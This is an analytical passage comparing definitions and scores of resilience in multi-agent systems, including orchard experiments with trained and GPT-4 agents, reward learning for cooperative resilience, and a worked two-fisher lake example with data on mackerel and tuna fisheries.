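Another difficulty is that a repair can act as a disturbance when aspirations follow experience. Suppose robot A uses the learning rule above while one charger is broken. Its payoff is 16 parcels an hour, so its aspiration gradually rises from 10 towards 16. When the charger is working again, taking turns gives A only 10, which no longer meets its aspiration, so A starts trying other behaviour. The resilience game as Goodrich and colleagues present it would not capture this, because each disturbance has its own game and an agent's aspiration does not depend on earlier games.

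### Other definitions of "good enough"

Several researchers define "good enough" without a single fixed aspiration. For Stirling and colleagues, an option is in satisficing equilibrium if its benefits at least match its costs and no other option offers more benefit for the same cost, or the same benefit for less. Their definition needs no aspiration level, but someone has to express benefits and costs in comparable units.

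*Satisficing Equilibrium* (Pradelski and Tarbush, 2024) uses rankings instead. Each agent i has a number kᵢ, and a joint plan is an equilibrium if every agent's action is among its kᵢ best responses to what the others do. When every kᵢ is 1, this is a Nash equilibrium in which no agent chooses at random, which exists in only about 63% of games. If just one agent will accept its second-best action, an equilibrium exists in all but a small fraction of games, and that fraction shrinks quickly as the number of agents grows.

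They illustrate the idea with a game that Arad and Rubinstein tested on people in 2012. Two players each ask for between 11 and 20 shekels and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets 20 more. No pair of requests is stable if both players insist on their best response, because one player can always gain by undercutting the other or by going back up to 20. If both accept their second-best action, the stable pairs are 20 and 20, or 19 and 20. Participants tended to ask for high amounts, which fits agents who accept one of their top four actions.

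Rankings make aspirations unnecessary, but they don't measure the size of a loss. With one charger, taking turns ranks second of robot C's two options. With k = 2, C would count as satisficed whichever option it took, and whether it needed 4 or 6 parcels an hour to stay in business. The approach is more informative when agents have many options.

Rajasekaran, Bansal and Vardi, in *Multi-Agent Systems with Quantitative Satisficing Goals*, keep thresholds but allow each agent to have several. They start from the problem that a payoff-maximising agent will abandon a good arrangement for a tiny gain. In a simplified version of their example, the first agent can take a small reward now or hand control to the second. The second agent can then stay and collect 1, ½, ¼ and so on in successive rounds, or move on, which gives the first agent a large reward. A maximiser never moves on, because staying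 always adds something. The first agent foresees this and takes the small reward, leaving the second with nothing. If the second agent wants a total of only 1.9, it can move on after five rounds, and both do better.

A single threshold allows only two results, success and failure. With several thresholds, an agent tries to meet as many as it can but still ignores gains that do not take it past another one. If firm C had thresholds of 4 and 8 parcels an hour, it would have no reason to overstay to reach 7, but it would have one if the second threshold were 6. This seems a better model of most firms than either a single target or maximizing parcels, although the designer has more thresholds to choose.

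### Counting the disturbances a plan can take

Goodrich and colleagues treat each disturbance as a separate case, but disturbances can also accumulate. *Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems* (Grover, Zubia and colleagues, 2026) measures the breaking point, which is the number of disturbances it takes to push an agent's probability of success below the required level. In this model, a disturbance overrides one of the agent's decisions, as when wind blows a drone sideways.

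Suppose a drone must reach its target with a probability above 0.8. One gust makes it crash on a short route beside some trees, while a longer route takes two gusts. The worst-case breaking points of these two strategies are therefore 1 and 2. Grover and colleagues also calculate the expected number of gusts needed to break each strategy. The first fails if a gust strikes on 20% of flights, an average of 0.2 gusts per flight. The second fails if two gusts strike on 20% of flights, an average of 0.4. For strategies that can withstand any finite number of disturbances, they measure how frequent the disturbances must be to cause failure.

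This measure makes finer distinctions than a yes or no for each disturbance. It also avoids two problems that Grover and colleagues see in other approaches. Treating wind as random noise can hide a crucial decision, and assuming that the wind is always as bad as possible can rule out efficient routes unnecessarily.

The model can include a second agent, but it assumes that this agent and the disturbances work together to make the first one fail. That assumption fits an enemy better than it fits robot C, which wants electricity and has no interest in A's failure for its own sake. The model also counts all disturbances equally, so a brief gust matters as much as a storm.

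In the resilience game, it could similarly be useful to count how many outside disturbances it takes before some member has a reason to deviate. For simple turn-taking at the depot, the answer is one. If A pays C when a charger fails, the agreement survives the first failure, and the firms could then check whether it would survive a second.

*Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas* (2026) also studies agents with conflicting interests but uses a different standard. It compares the agents' collective well-being with and without a disruption, instead of checking whether any agent would gain by deviating. A stable plan that leaves everyone badly off would score poorly by that standard.

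## Cooperative resilience: measuring the group's joint welfare under disruption

A group has cooperative resilience if it can protect its joint welfare when something goes wrong. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues apply the term to groups of people, machines or both, and say such a group must be able to anticipate, prepare for, resist, recover from and transform in response to disruptions.

The researchers chose joint welfare as their standard because they work in cooperative AI, a field that aims to help people and machines find ways to make each other better off. They use "transform" to mean that the group ends up in a different configuration, which may be better or worse than the old one. They include transformation because psychologists and economists often count growth after hardship as part of resilience.

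The definition suits mixed-motive groups because it covers disturbances from outside and inside the group and doesn't require the group to return to its old state. But analysts can't measure joint welfare directly, so most of the work is quantifying it.

### The four-stage score

The score compares how a group does with a disruption and without one. It has four stages:

1. Choose indicators of well-being and record each one over time. The curve without the disruption is the reference curve, R(t), and the curve with it is the performance curve, P(t). If each agent has its own curve, combine them into one for the group.
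2. For each indicator, score the group's response to each disruption.
3. For each indicator, combine the scores for successive disruptions.
4. Combine the indicators into one score.

The reference curve shows the group's normal performance, which need not be ideal. A higher value of any indicator must mean greater well-being, so an analyst would measure equality rather than inequality.

The second stage uses a formula from a 2014 paper by the engineer Bilal Ayyub. Like the resilience triangle, it compares areas under curves. Let tᵢ be the time when the disruption strikes, t_f the time when performance is lowest and t_r the end of the recovery period. The failure profile F and the recovery profile G are

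F = ∫ P(t) dt / ∫ R(t) dt, taken from tᵢ to t_f, and

G = ∫ P(t) dt / ∫ R(t) dt, taken from t_f to t_r.

A profile of 1 means that the group did as well as usual, and a profile above 1 means that it did better. The score for the disruption is

J = (tᵢ + F(t_f − tᵢ) + G(t_r − t_f)) / t_r.

In Chacón Chamorro's (2025) slides on the method, *Resiliencia en sistemas multiagentes y la experiencia de un doctorado*, the recovery period ends when the next disruption begins, even if recovery is incomplete.

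Suppose a charger at the depot weakens two hours into the day. Deliveries fall steadily from 30 to 18 parcels an hour over the next two hours, then climb steadily to 24 over four hours. During the decline the robots deliver 48 parcels instead of 60, so F is 0.8. During the recovery they deliver 84 instead of 120, so G is 0.7. The score is

J = (2 + 0.8 × 2 + 0.7 × 4) / 8 = 0.8.

The first two hours count as perfect performance. Without them, the score would be 0.73.

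The third stage adjusts for improvement or decline. If the first two disruptions score J₁ and J₂, the combined score is

((J₁ + J₂) / 2) × (1 + J₂ − J₁),

with anything below 0 raised to 0 and anything above 1 lowered to 1. The analyst then combines this result with the score for the third disruption in the same way, and so on. The aim is to reward groups that learn from one disruption how to handle the next. A group that scores 0.8 and then 0.9 gets 0.85 × 1.1 = 0.935, while one that scores 0.9 and then 0.8 gets 0.765.

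As a result, a group that scores 0.9 in both disruptions gets 0.9 overall, less than the 0.935 of a group that did worse in the first and equally well in the second. An analyst who wants to reward learning may accept this ranking, but customers who needed their parcels during the first disruption probably would not.

The last stage takes the harmonic mean of the indicators, which gives extra weight to low values. If deliveries score 0.8 and equality scores 0.4, the harmonic mean is 0.53, compared with an ordinary average of 0.6.

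In the score, F measures resistance, G measures recovery, and the third stage is meant to capture transformation. No term measures anticipation or preparation, which are also part of the definition, so they affect the score only if they reduce later losses.

### An orchard shared by trained agents or GPT-4 agents

Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues tested the score in 2024 in Melting Pot 2.0, a collection of simulated worlds for studying groups of agents. In the world they used, several agents share an orchard, and each tries to eat as many apples as possible. Apples grow back faster on a tree with more apples left, but a tree disappears for good once someone eats its last apple. Each agent therefore gains by eating now, even though the group would do better if everyone held back.

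The researchers compared two kinds of agents. Agents of the first kind each had their own neural network and learned by trial and error over 769 episodes without disruptions, earning one point per apple. Agents of the second kind had modules for memory, planning and reflection, and used GPT-4, a language model released in 2023, which received a written description of what the agent could see.

In nine scenarios, apples suddenly vanished once, twice or three times. Each apple had a 30%, 50% or 70% chance of vanishing, but every tree kept at least one. In three other scenarios, two bots that harvested without restraint joined the orchard for a short, medium or long time. The researchers ran five episodes of each scenario and used four indicators: apples per agent, trees per agent, equality of consumption, and how long agents went hungry.

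Scores generally fell as disruptions became larger or more frequent. The trained agents mostly did better than the GPT-4 agents when apples vanished, perhaps because they had often faced scarcity in training. The GPT-4 agents did better in all three scenarios with bots. In the plotted examples, the trained agents kept eating at the same rate after the bots had left, while the GPT-4 agents changed their behaviour and the number of apples moved back towards its normal course.

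These comparisons between the two kinds of agents are rough. Each kind had its own reference curve, so a score measures how much a group lost relative to its own usual performance. The disruptions also differed in length, because the trained agents all moved at once, while the GPT-4 agents took turns carrying out whole plans. The bots' shortest visit lasted 25 time steps for the trained agents and five rounds for the GPT-4 agents.

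### Why some scores rose with more disruptions

A few results went against the general trend. When each apple had a 30% chance of vanishing, the trained agents scored higher with three disruptions than with two. The GPT-4 agents did the same when the chance was 50%. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues suggest that the groups tolerated later disruptions better after experiencing earlier ones.

This is possible for the GPT-4 agents, which had a memory, but unlikely for the trained agents, which had feedforward networks and so responded only to their current observations. A trained agent may behave differently after a disruption because the orchard has changed, but it cannot remember the disruption and prepare for another.

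Chance is a simpler explanation. The trained agents also scored lower with two small disruptions than with two medium ones, so one unusually low score for two small disruptions would explain both of their odd results. Similarly, the GPT-4 agents scored the same with two medium disruptions as with two large ones, so one low score for two medium disruptions would explain both of theirs. Such flukes are likely with only five episodes per scenario.

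The scoring rule may also produce the pattern by itself. The paper defines tᵢ as the time of the incident. If the clock starts at the beginning of the episode, a later disruption gets credit for all the time before it, including time when the group was suffering from an earlier disruption. Suppose an episode lasts 500 steps and a group performs at 70% of its normal level from the first disruption until the end, whether or not others follow. With disruptions at the times used for the trained agents, the scores would be:

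| Disruptions at step | Steps below normal | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 250 | 250 | 0.85 |
| 50 and 250 | 450 | 0.88 |
| 50, 250 and 400 | 450 | 0.94 |

This group learns nothing and is worse off in the second and third cases than in the first, but its score rises each time. If timing restarted at each disruption, all three scores would be 0.7. To show that a group learned, researchers would need to give it the same disruption twice under the same conditions and compare the losses directly.

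### Humans and GPT-4 agents in the same orchard

A year later, *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (Chacon-Chamorro, Pinzón and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4 agents with people. Both played in an orchard with six trees and room for 64 apples. A greedy bot harvested throughout each episode, and apples vanished in the same nine combinations of frequency and severity as before. The researchers told the human players to collect as many apples as they could and explained that a tree would disappear if someone took its last apple.

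Only some groups could communicate. In those groups, people sent voice messages of up to ten seconds, and GPT-4 agents sent up to 50 words of text. All groups went through the scenarios in order of difficulty. After each scenario, the GPT-4 agents answered 20 questions about what had happened and stored the lessons for the next one.

The researchers also changed the reference curve, because a group that usually does poorly can score well when compared with its own usual level. Suppose one group normally keeps 60 apples in the orchard and another keeps 10, and a disruption leaves them with 45 and 9. Relative to their own references, the groups score 0.75 and 0.9, so the second group seems more resilient even though it has far fewer apples. The researchers therefore used the same baseline for all groups on each indicator, the median of the four groups' typical values. With a shared baseline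 of 35 apples, the two groups would score 1.29 and 0.26.

People were more resilient than GPT-4 agents across the scenarios. People who could communicate did best, but only slightly better than people who could not, since both groups kept high scores as disruptions became worse. GPT-4 agents that could not communicate did much worse as difficulty increased. Those that could communicate kept high scores in several intermediate scenarios, but their scores still dropped sharply when disruptions were both frequent and severe.

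The clearest difference was that people left more apples and trees, while GPT-4 agents tended to strip the orchard by the end. Both groups got apples at similar intervals, so the researchers think people probably spared the last apple on a tree and GPT-4 agents did not.

The researchers then gave people a harder test, with slower regrowth and 1,000 steps, four times as many as before. They left out the GPT-4 agents, whose orchards had collapsed within 250 steps. People who could communicate scored above 0.79 in all nine scenarios. People who couldn't communicate also did well, apart from one clear drop. On average, about a quarter of the apples and 60% of the trees remained.

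In the shorter test, most messages from both people and GPT-4 agents described the orchard. People asked more questions, and GPT-4 agents more often announced their own plans. Few messages proposed a joint strategy or made an agreement. Communication therefore seems to have helped the GPT-4 agents mainly by spreading information. That is encouraging for groups that lack information, but it gives little evidence about groups that would have to negotiate, such as the three firms at the depot.

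The study is good evidence that these GPT-4 agents managed a shared resource badly, but weaker evidence about resilience, because the shared baseline mixes resilience with ordinary performance. In the example above, the group with 10 apples would score only 0.29 even without any disruption. Part of the gap between people and GPT-4 agents may therefore reflect how they harvest in normal times. Another limitation is that the scenarios came in a fixed order, so players were more experienced by the time they reached the hardest ones. The researchers suggest that other language-model agents with similar designs may share these weaknesses, but they tested only GPT-4, and current models are far more capable.

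The printed formula also needs correcting because it defines each profile as the integral of P(t)/R(t) without dividing by the length of the period. With the durations from the depot example, a group that lost nothing would score 2.75. The paper describes 1 as a match with the baseline, so the researchers almost certainly meant the average of P(t)/R(t). The paper also sets out the score without the stage that rewards improvement from one disruption to the next.

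### Learning incentives from ranked behaviour

Measuring resilience was the first step in the project. In a poster, *Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano described their plan to rank agents' behaviour by its resilience and then work out which rewards would encourage the most resilient behaviour. They carried out this plan in *Learning Reward Functions for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which they later revised as *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas*.

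The researchers used a smaller orchard, an 8 × 8 grid with two agents and one tree with 16 apples. Both agents could see everything. The researchers first recorded 500 episodes in which the agents moved at random and some apples vanished halfway through. They then ranked these episodes by cooperative resilience, using consumption, available apples, equality and hunger as indicators.

Next they looked for a reward function, a rule that gives agents points for each state of the orchard, under which the more resilient episodes would earn more points. In one version, whenever episode 1 ranks above episode 2, the penalty for a reward function is

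max(0, δ − (R₁ − R₂)),

where R₁ and R₂ are the points that each episode earns in total and δ is the lead that episode 1 should have. If δ is 1 and the episodes earn 5 and 4.4 points, the penalty is 0.4. The computer adjusts the reward function to make the sum of these penalties as small as possible.

The researchers tried 27 ways of doing this. Some produced agents that scored highly on resilience because they preserved the apples by eating very little. The researchers therefore chose among the methods by several criteria, including how much the agents ate. The selected method combined the learned reward with a point for each apple an agent ate itself. The learned reward used six features the researchers had designed, such as the number of apples left and each agent's distance from the nearest one.

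They tested the resulting agents in 500 episodes of up to 5,000 steps. Each episode had three disruptions: some apples vanished, regrowth slowed for a while, and one agent moved at random for 150 steps. The agents ate the last apple in only 13.2% of episodes. They ate more and made the orchard last longer than agents that moved at random, agents trained only to eat, and agents trained with QMIX, a standard method for training teams of agents. Their resilience scores were significantly higher than the first two groups' scores, but not significantly higher than the QMIX agents'. One agent tended to roam while the other stayed near the edge of the grid, so they rarely competed for the same apples.

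The researchers repeated the process in a 16 × 16 orchard with four agents and three trees, using 400 random episodes for learning and 50 for each test:

| | Learned reward plus own apples | Own apples only | Random movement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average resilience score | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.27 |
| Average apples eaten | 22.9 | 16.7 | 14.5 |
| Average length of episode in steps | 1,923 | 1,450 | 760 |
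| Episodes in which agents ate the last apple | 6 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 50 of 50 |

The difference in resilience between the first two groups was not significant (0.075, with a standard error of about 0.09), but the differences in apples eaten and in length were.

The researchers used the same kind of score to rank the random episodes and to judge the trained agents. They argue that this is not directly circular, because the agents never saw the score, only the rewards inferred from it. That is true, but a method designed to raise a score is likely to do well on it. The longer episodes and larger harvests are better evidence that the agents managed the orchard well.

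The method also has practical limits. It requires a full view of the system and the exact time of each disruption. It compares pairs of episodes, so computation grows with the square of the number of episodes. The best version depended on features chosen by people who understood the orchard, although the researchers think simpler inputs might work with more data.

For a mixed-motive group, a bigger limitation is that one designer sets every agent's reward. The three firms at the depot could train their robots with a shared reward, but firm C might then retrain its robot to maximise C's deliveries. The study does not test what would happen if one agent went back to maximising only its own apples.

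### Group resilience in reinforcement learning

A related standard is group resilience, which requires a group to keep at least a share C_K of its earlier performance after any change of size K or less. It first appeared in work by Keren, Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2021), *Collaboration Promotes Group Resilience in Multi-Agent AI*. The researchers measure performance by the group's total reward, U. If M is the original environment, M′ a changed one and δ(M, M′) the distance between them, the requirement is

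U(M′) ≥ C_K · U(M) whenever δ(M, M′) ≤ K.

The experiments used a weaker version, which requires this only on average over random changes.

The researchers tested agents in three simulated worlds. In Cleanup, agents can pick apples or clean a river, and apples stop growing if nobody cleans. In Harvest, apples grow back faster near other apples. In the third world, taxis carry passengers around a grid. After the agents had trained for a long time, the world changed (for example, walls appeared or passengers moved), and the agents kept learning. The tests therefore measured how well the agents could relearn, whereas the orchard tests used agents that had finished training.

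The researchers compared agents that could not communicate with agents that followed four different rules. Three of the rules involved "misalignment", which is roughly how much an agent's experience surprises it. For instance, a taxi that finds its usual street blocked might tell the others. The table shows the average share of reward that groups kept after the largest changes:

| What agents communicate | Cleanup | Harvest | Taxis |
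| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Their most surprising experiences | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Signals meant to reduce their own surprise | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Signals meant to reduce the group's surprise | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| Signals meant to influence others | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.38 |

Communication helped in every case after large changes but less consistently after small ones, when taxis that tried to reduce their own surprise did no better than silent ones. Keren and colleagues also conclude that agents generally do better by attending to the group's surprise than to their own. This was clear in Cleanup, but in the other two worlds the results were evenly split across the three sizes of change. Each average came from only eight runs, so small differences are weak evidence.

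The later version, *Collaboration Promotes Group Resilience in Multi-Agent RL*, adds a mine where one agent can dig iron alone but two are needed to dig gold. Agents that shared surprising experiences again recovered better than those that did not.

As in the orchard, a group that performs poorly can look resilient. Robots that never deliver anything pass the test for every C_K, because their total is zero before and after the change. The researchers acknowledge this and recommend also considering the group's normal reward. Doing so strengthens their conclusion in Cleanup, where agents that attended to the group's surprise earned about 11.4 before the change, compared with 3.6 for silent agents, so they kept a larger share of a larger reward. The 2025 version also offers a definition that divides the reward in each environment by the best any group could achieve there. This accounts for environments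 that have become harder, but robots that deliver nothing would still pass.

However, a team's performance in normal conditions does not reliably predict its resilience. Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, ran 82,620 experiments on teams that controlled robot hands, drones, traffic lights and power grids. They measured resilience by disturbing a team, removing the disturbance and recording how much reward the team earned afterwards. Teams that did well in normal conditions also tended to recover well from mild disturbances, but this link weakened as the disturbances became more severe.

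Resilience didn't carry over reliably from one type of disturbance to another. A team that recovered after every agent received slightly wrong information might not recover after one agent received very wrong information. A single resilience score therefore applies only to the disturbances tested. All the agents in a team shared one reward, so these results concern coordination rather than conflict.

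### Adding up the members' welfare

Group resilience uses the total reward, which can hide one member's loss behind another's gain. The four-stage score leaves the analyst free to combine the members' results in other ways, and the choice can change which outcome looks best. After a charger fails at the depot, the robots can keep taking turns or C can overstay. Here are four ways of comparing these outcomes:

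| Measure | Both chargers work | One fails, robots take turns | One fails, C overstays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total parcels per hour | 30 | 30 | 26 |
| Parcels of the worst-off firm | 10 | 4 | 7 |
| Equality (1 minus the Gini index) | 1 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Harmonic mean of each firm's share of its old deliveries | 1 | 0.73 | 0.84 |

Taking turns is better by the total, but overstaying is better by the other three measures. A single owner of all three robots would probably use the total, because that owner would collect all the fees. With separate owners, using the total means a parcel gained by firm A makes up for one lost by firm C. Firm C has no reason to agree to this unless A shares the gain.

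The other measures also assume that a parcel is worth the same to every firm. A firm with large debts may need its last few parcels far more than a firm with savings, and none of the four rows shows this. The analyst could weight each firm's parcels by its need, but firms would then have a reason to exaggerate their needs.

### How far equality and the harmonic mean help

The best reply to the complaint about hidden losses is that the four-stage score can include equality as an indicator alongside totals. The harmonic mean then prevents a high total from fully making up for low equality. If a charger is broken all day and the robots take turns, deliveries score 1 and equality scores 0.73. The combined score is 0.85, which reflects a problem that the total misses. The harmonic mean also prevents a group from scoring well just because everyone is equally poor. If each firm delivered 4 parcels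 an hour, equality would be perfect, but the combined score would be only 0.57.

This reply answers the simplest version of the complaint, but the result still depends on the choice of indicators. If C overstays, deliveries score 0.87 and equality scores 0.90, for a combined score of 0.88. By this measure, C's overstaying improves the depot's cooperative resilience. If the analyst adds the share of orders filled as a third indicator, deliveries in effect count twice, because that share carries the same information as total deliveries. Taking turns then scores 0.89 and overstaying 0.88, which reverses the order. The orchard studies similarly treat apples and trees as separate indicators, although both measure how much of the resource is left.

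The harmonic mean gives extra weight to weak indicators, but these may not reflect how the weakest members fare. Giving each agent its own indicator, as the incentive study did for consumption, helps. At the depot, taking turns gives the firms 160%, 100% and 40% of their old deliveries. The ordinary average is 1, but the harmonic mean is 0.73. Firm A's gain still offsets part of C's loss, since the score would be 0.67 if A had stayed at 100%. In a large group, one member's loss barely changes the score, even with individual indicators. If one of 100 firms falls to 40% and the others stay the same, the harmonic mean is 0.985.

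A Gini index also doesn't show who has lost. It would be the same if A and C swapped places, even though the two firms would disagree strongly about whether the swap mattered.

Someone must also decide who belongs to the group. In the human comparison, equality fell slightly when players could communicate, and Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues think this was because the players kept the greedy bot away from the apples. If so, the index included the bot's share when measuring equality, and the players scored lower for protecting the apples.

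## One shared fishery judged by each definition

To make the definitions easier to compare, this section applies them all to the same invented group, Ana and Ben, the only two people who fish a lake. The lake suits this comparison better than the depot because a fish stock can have a resting state to return to, which the depot lacks.

The lake can hold at most 100 tonnes of fish. If x is the stock in tonnes, t the time in years and H the total annual catch,

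dx/dt = x(1 − x/100) − H.

Ana and Ben each take a fixed catch of either 8 or 16 tonnes a year. At first both take 8 and the stock is 80 tonnes. At that stock level, the fish add 16 tonnes a year, as much as Ana and Ben catch together.

### Return time and the largest survivable shock

| Annual catches | Stock settles at | Stock collapses below | Largest shock it survives | Return time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
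| 8 and 8 | 80 | 20 | 60 | 1.7 years |
| 16 and 8 | 60 | 40 | 20 | 5 years |
| 16 and 16 | Never settles | Always collapses | None | None |

If Ben doubles his catch, the largest shock the stock can survive falls by two-thirds. The total catch rises from 16 to 24 tonnes, so the fishery looks better to anyone who counts only landings. Basin stability, measured over starting stocks between 0 and 100 tonnes, falls less, from 80% to 60%.

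The longer return time matters when shocks repeat. Suppose disease kills 15 tonnes of fish every five years. If both fishers take 8 tonnes, the stock drops from 80 to 65 and recovers to 79 before the next outbreak. If Ben takes 16, the stock drops from 60 to 45 and recovers only to 49.5. The next outbreak reduces it to 34.5 and it collapses, although neither outbreak killed as much as 20 tonnes.

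Ben's decision is a different kind of disturbance from an outbreak because it changes the equation rather than the number of fish. *Resilience of dynamical systems* sorts measures by the kind of disturbance they suit. Return time and distance to the edge of the basin suit sudden changes of state. For a change in the equation, the paper lists the distance to bifurcation, which is how far a quantity such as H can move before the steady state disappears. The fish never add more than 25 tonnes a year, so at a total catch of 16 tonnes this distance is 9 tonnes. Ben's extra 8 tonnes reduce it to 1.

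### Limits with and without Ben's help

Suppose Ana needs to catch at least 5 tonnes a year to stay in business, Ben needs at least 4, and the stock must stay above 5 tonnes. For this calculation, each can choose any catch from their own minimum up to 16. If both take the minimum, the total is 9, which the fish can replace if the stock is at least 10 tonnes. The joint viability kernel is therefore x ≥ 10.

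Ana's position is less secure. If Ben may take up to 16, the lowest total catch she can guarantee is 5 + 16 = 21, which the fish can replace only if the stock is at least 30. Her guaranteed kernel is therefore x ≥ 30. With a stock between 10 and 30, she can stay in business only if Ben limits his catch.

When Ben takes 16 tonnes and Ana takes 8, the stock of 60 tonnes is well inside both kernels, so neither fisher's limits are in danger yet. Suppose a shock then kills 50 tonnes and leaves 10. The stock is lost by the basin measure, because the fishers keep taking 24 tonnes, but it is just viable by the joint kernel, because they could both cut their catches to the minimum that same day.

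### Time to agree when growth halves

Now suppose pollution halves the growth of the fish. The stock can then grow by at most 12.5 tonnes a year, so a total catch of 16 is no longer sustainable. The minimum catch of 9 is sustainable if the stock is at least 23.5 tonnes when the fishers switch to it. Below that, they could save the stock only by taking less than they need.

The fishers' switching resilience depends on whether they agree in time. If both keep taking 8 while they negotiate, the stock takes about 12 years to fall from 80 to 23.5. If one doubles their own catch when growth halves, they have 4.4 years to agree, and if both do, they have 2.7 years. If Ben had doubled his catch long before, so that the stock started at 60, they would have 3 years.

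Real negotiations can take longer than twelve years. Bylett (2026), in *Still no agreement for yellowfin tun allocation*, reports that members of ICCAT, the body that manages Atlantic tuna, had again failed to divide up the yellowfin catch, and that fleets had exceeded the agreed total for 12 years. Mullon and Mullon (2016), in *A constraint-based framework to study rationality, competition and cooperation in fisheries*, cite Alcock's study of the collapse of Canadian cod. Alcock attributed the collapse partly to small-scale and industrial fishers disputing their shares, which delayed cuts in the catch until it was too late.

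### The fishers' incentives

Let each fisher's payoff be the long-run annual catch, or zero if the stock collapses. The resilience game consists of two games, one without a shock and one in which 50 tonnes of fish die after the stock has settled.

| Annual catches | Payoffs without a shock | Payoffs with a shock of 50 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both take 8 | 8 each | 8 each |
| Ana takes 16, Ben 8 | Ana 16, Ben 8 | 0 each |
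| Ana takes 8, Ben 16 | Ana 8, Ben 16 | 0 each |
| Both take 16 | 0 each | 0 each |

Without a shock, the Nash equilibria are the two plans in which exactly one fisher takes 16. That fisher would lose by cutting back, and the other would destroy the stock by catching more. With the shock, these plans are no longer equilibria, and both fishers taking 8 becomes an equilibrium. Both taking 16 is technically an equilibrium too, since neither fisher can save the stock alone.

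No plan is an equilibrium in both games, even if the fishers choose their catches at random, so the resilience game has no solution for fishers who maximise their catch. But if each is content with 8 tonnes, both taking 8 is a satisficing equilibrium in both games. If each wants 9, no plan satisfies both, even without a shock.

These results depend on the size and probability of the shock. If every possible shock kills less than 20 tonnes, a plan in which one fisher takes 16 tonnes and the other takes 8 passes every test. If a 50-tonne shock has probability p, Ben gets 16(1 − p) tonnes on average by doubling his catch and 8 by holding back, so he expects to gain by doubling whenever he thinks p is below one half.

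Goal-based resilience can favour destroying the stock. Suppose each of the two fishers aims to land 100 tonnes within ten years. If each takes 8 tonnes a year, they land only 80 each. If each takes 16 tonnes a year, the stock runs out after about 7.3 years, but both achieve their goals by landing 117 tonnes each. To avoid this result, an analyst would have to include the surviving stock in the goal.

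### The welfare score

Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues counted the arrival of greedy harvesters as a disruption, so their score also applies to Ben's decision. Once the stock has settled at 60, the catch is 24/16 = 1.5 times its earlier level, and the stock is 60/80 = 0.75 times its earlier level. The harmonic mean of the two ratios is exactly 1, so by this score the fishery has lost nothing.

Adding equality changes the score slightly, to 0.94. The Gini index of catches of 16 and 8 is 0.17, so equality falls from 1 to 0.83. But equality does not measure the danger to the stock either. If the analyst replaced the size of the stock with the largest shock it can survive, that ratio would be 20/60 = 0.33, and combining it with the catch alone would give a score of 0.55.

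The score also depends on when it is measured. In the first year after Ben doubles his catch, the stock still averages about 96% of its earlier level, and the score for catch and stock is 1.17, which makes his decision look like an improvement.

### The verdicts

In the table, the stock has settled before each disturbance.

| Definition | Disturbance | If both take 8 | If Ben takes 16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
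| Engineering: returns to its earlier level | 50 tonnes die | Resilient | Not resilient |
| Ecological: stays in its basin | 50 tonnes die | Resilient | Not resilient |
| Viability with both fishers' help | 50 tonnes die | Resilient | Resilient, but on the edge |
| Viability for Ana, whatever Ben does | 50 tonnes die | Resilient, but on the edge | Not resilient |
| Switching | Growth halves | 12 years to agree | 3 years to agree |
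| Fault tolerance: the stock survives | A fisher taking 8 doubles the catch | Resilient | Not resilient |
| Goal-based: each lands 80 tonnes in ten years | 50 tonnes die at the start | Resilient | Not resilient |
| Resilience game, maximising fishers | No shock, or 50 tonnes die | Not resilient | Not resilient |
| Resilience game, fishers content with 8 | No shock, or 50 tonnes die | Resilient | Not resilient |
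| Cooperative: catch and stock | Ben doubles his catch | Score of 1 before | Score of 1 after |
| Cooperative: catch, stock and equality | Ben doubles his catch | Score of 1 before | Score of 0.94 after |

Most definitions favour both fishers taking 8, but for different reasons, and two of them do not. These differences come from four disputes.

### What must be preserved

Ana and Ben might want to preserve a stock of 80 tonnes, a stable stock of any size, their own livelihoods or their equal shares. When Ben doubles his catch, the stock settles at a different size and the shares become unequal, but both fishers keep their livelihoods. Which of these matters most is a value judgment, which biologists can inform by estimating the size at which the stock would collapse and how often large shocks occur.

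Protecting one part of a fishery can put another at risk. *Fisheries regulatory regimes and resilience to climate change* gives the example of fishers who can easily move to new grounds. Their communities may be more resilient because they still have fish to catch when a stock shifts, but the fish may be less resilient because fishers can empty one area and move to the next.

Scientists can estimate the risk that a fish stock will fall below a scientific limit, but the estimate does not settle how much risk is acceptable. For mackerel in the north-east Atlantic, the limit is about 3.07 million tonnes, the smallest spawning stock that has produced plenty of young fish in the past. According to *Mackerel Scomber scombrus* (2025), by Iceland's Marine and Freshwater Research Institute, the catch advice for 2026 aimed at a 50% chance of being above this limit in 2027. *Kvoteråd for pelagiske arter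 2027* (2026), by Norway's marine research institute, Havforskningsinstituttet, reports that the advice for 2027 still carries a 33% risk of the stock falling below it in 2028.

### Who holds the controls

The joint kernel starts at 10 tonnes and Ana's guaranteed kernel at 30 because only the joint kernel depends on Ben cutting his catch when necessary. Whether he will is largely a factual question, which his past behaviour can help answer.

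The record on mackerel gives little reason to expect such restraint. SeafoodSource's *European Commission blasts Norway Faroe Islands over pelagic fishery management* explains that the countries around the north-east Atlantic generally agree on the total catch but not on how to divide it. Each then sets its own quota. The Marine and Freshwater Research Institute finds that catches have exceeded the scientific advice by an average of 39% since 2010, and that by 2025 the stock was below its limit.

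A partial agreement does not seem to have solved the problem. The EU, Norway and the Faroe Islands had a mackerel deal from 2014 to 2020, but it ended after Britain left the EU. By the institute's figures, total catches were 34% above the advice during those seven years and 29% above it in the next four. The comparison is rough, since the advice and the state of the stock also changed, but it gives no sign that the deal restrained the total catch.

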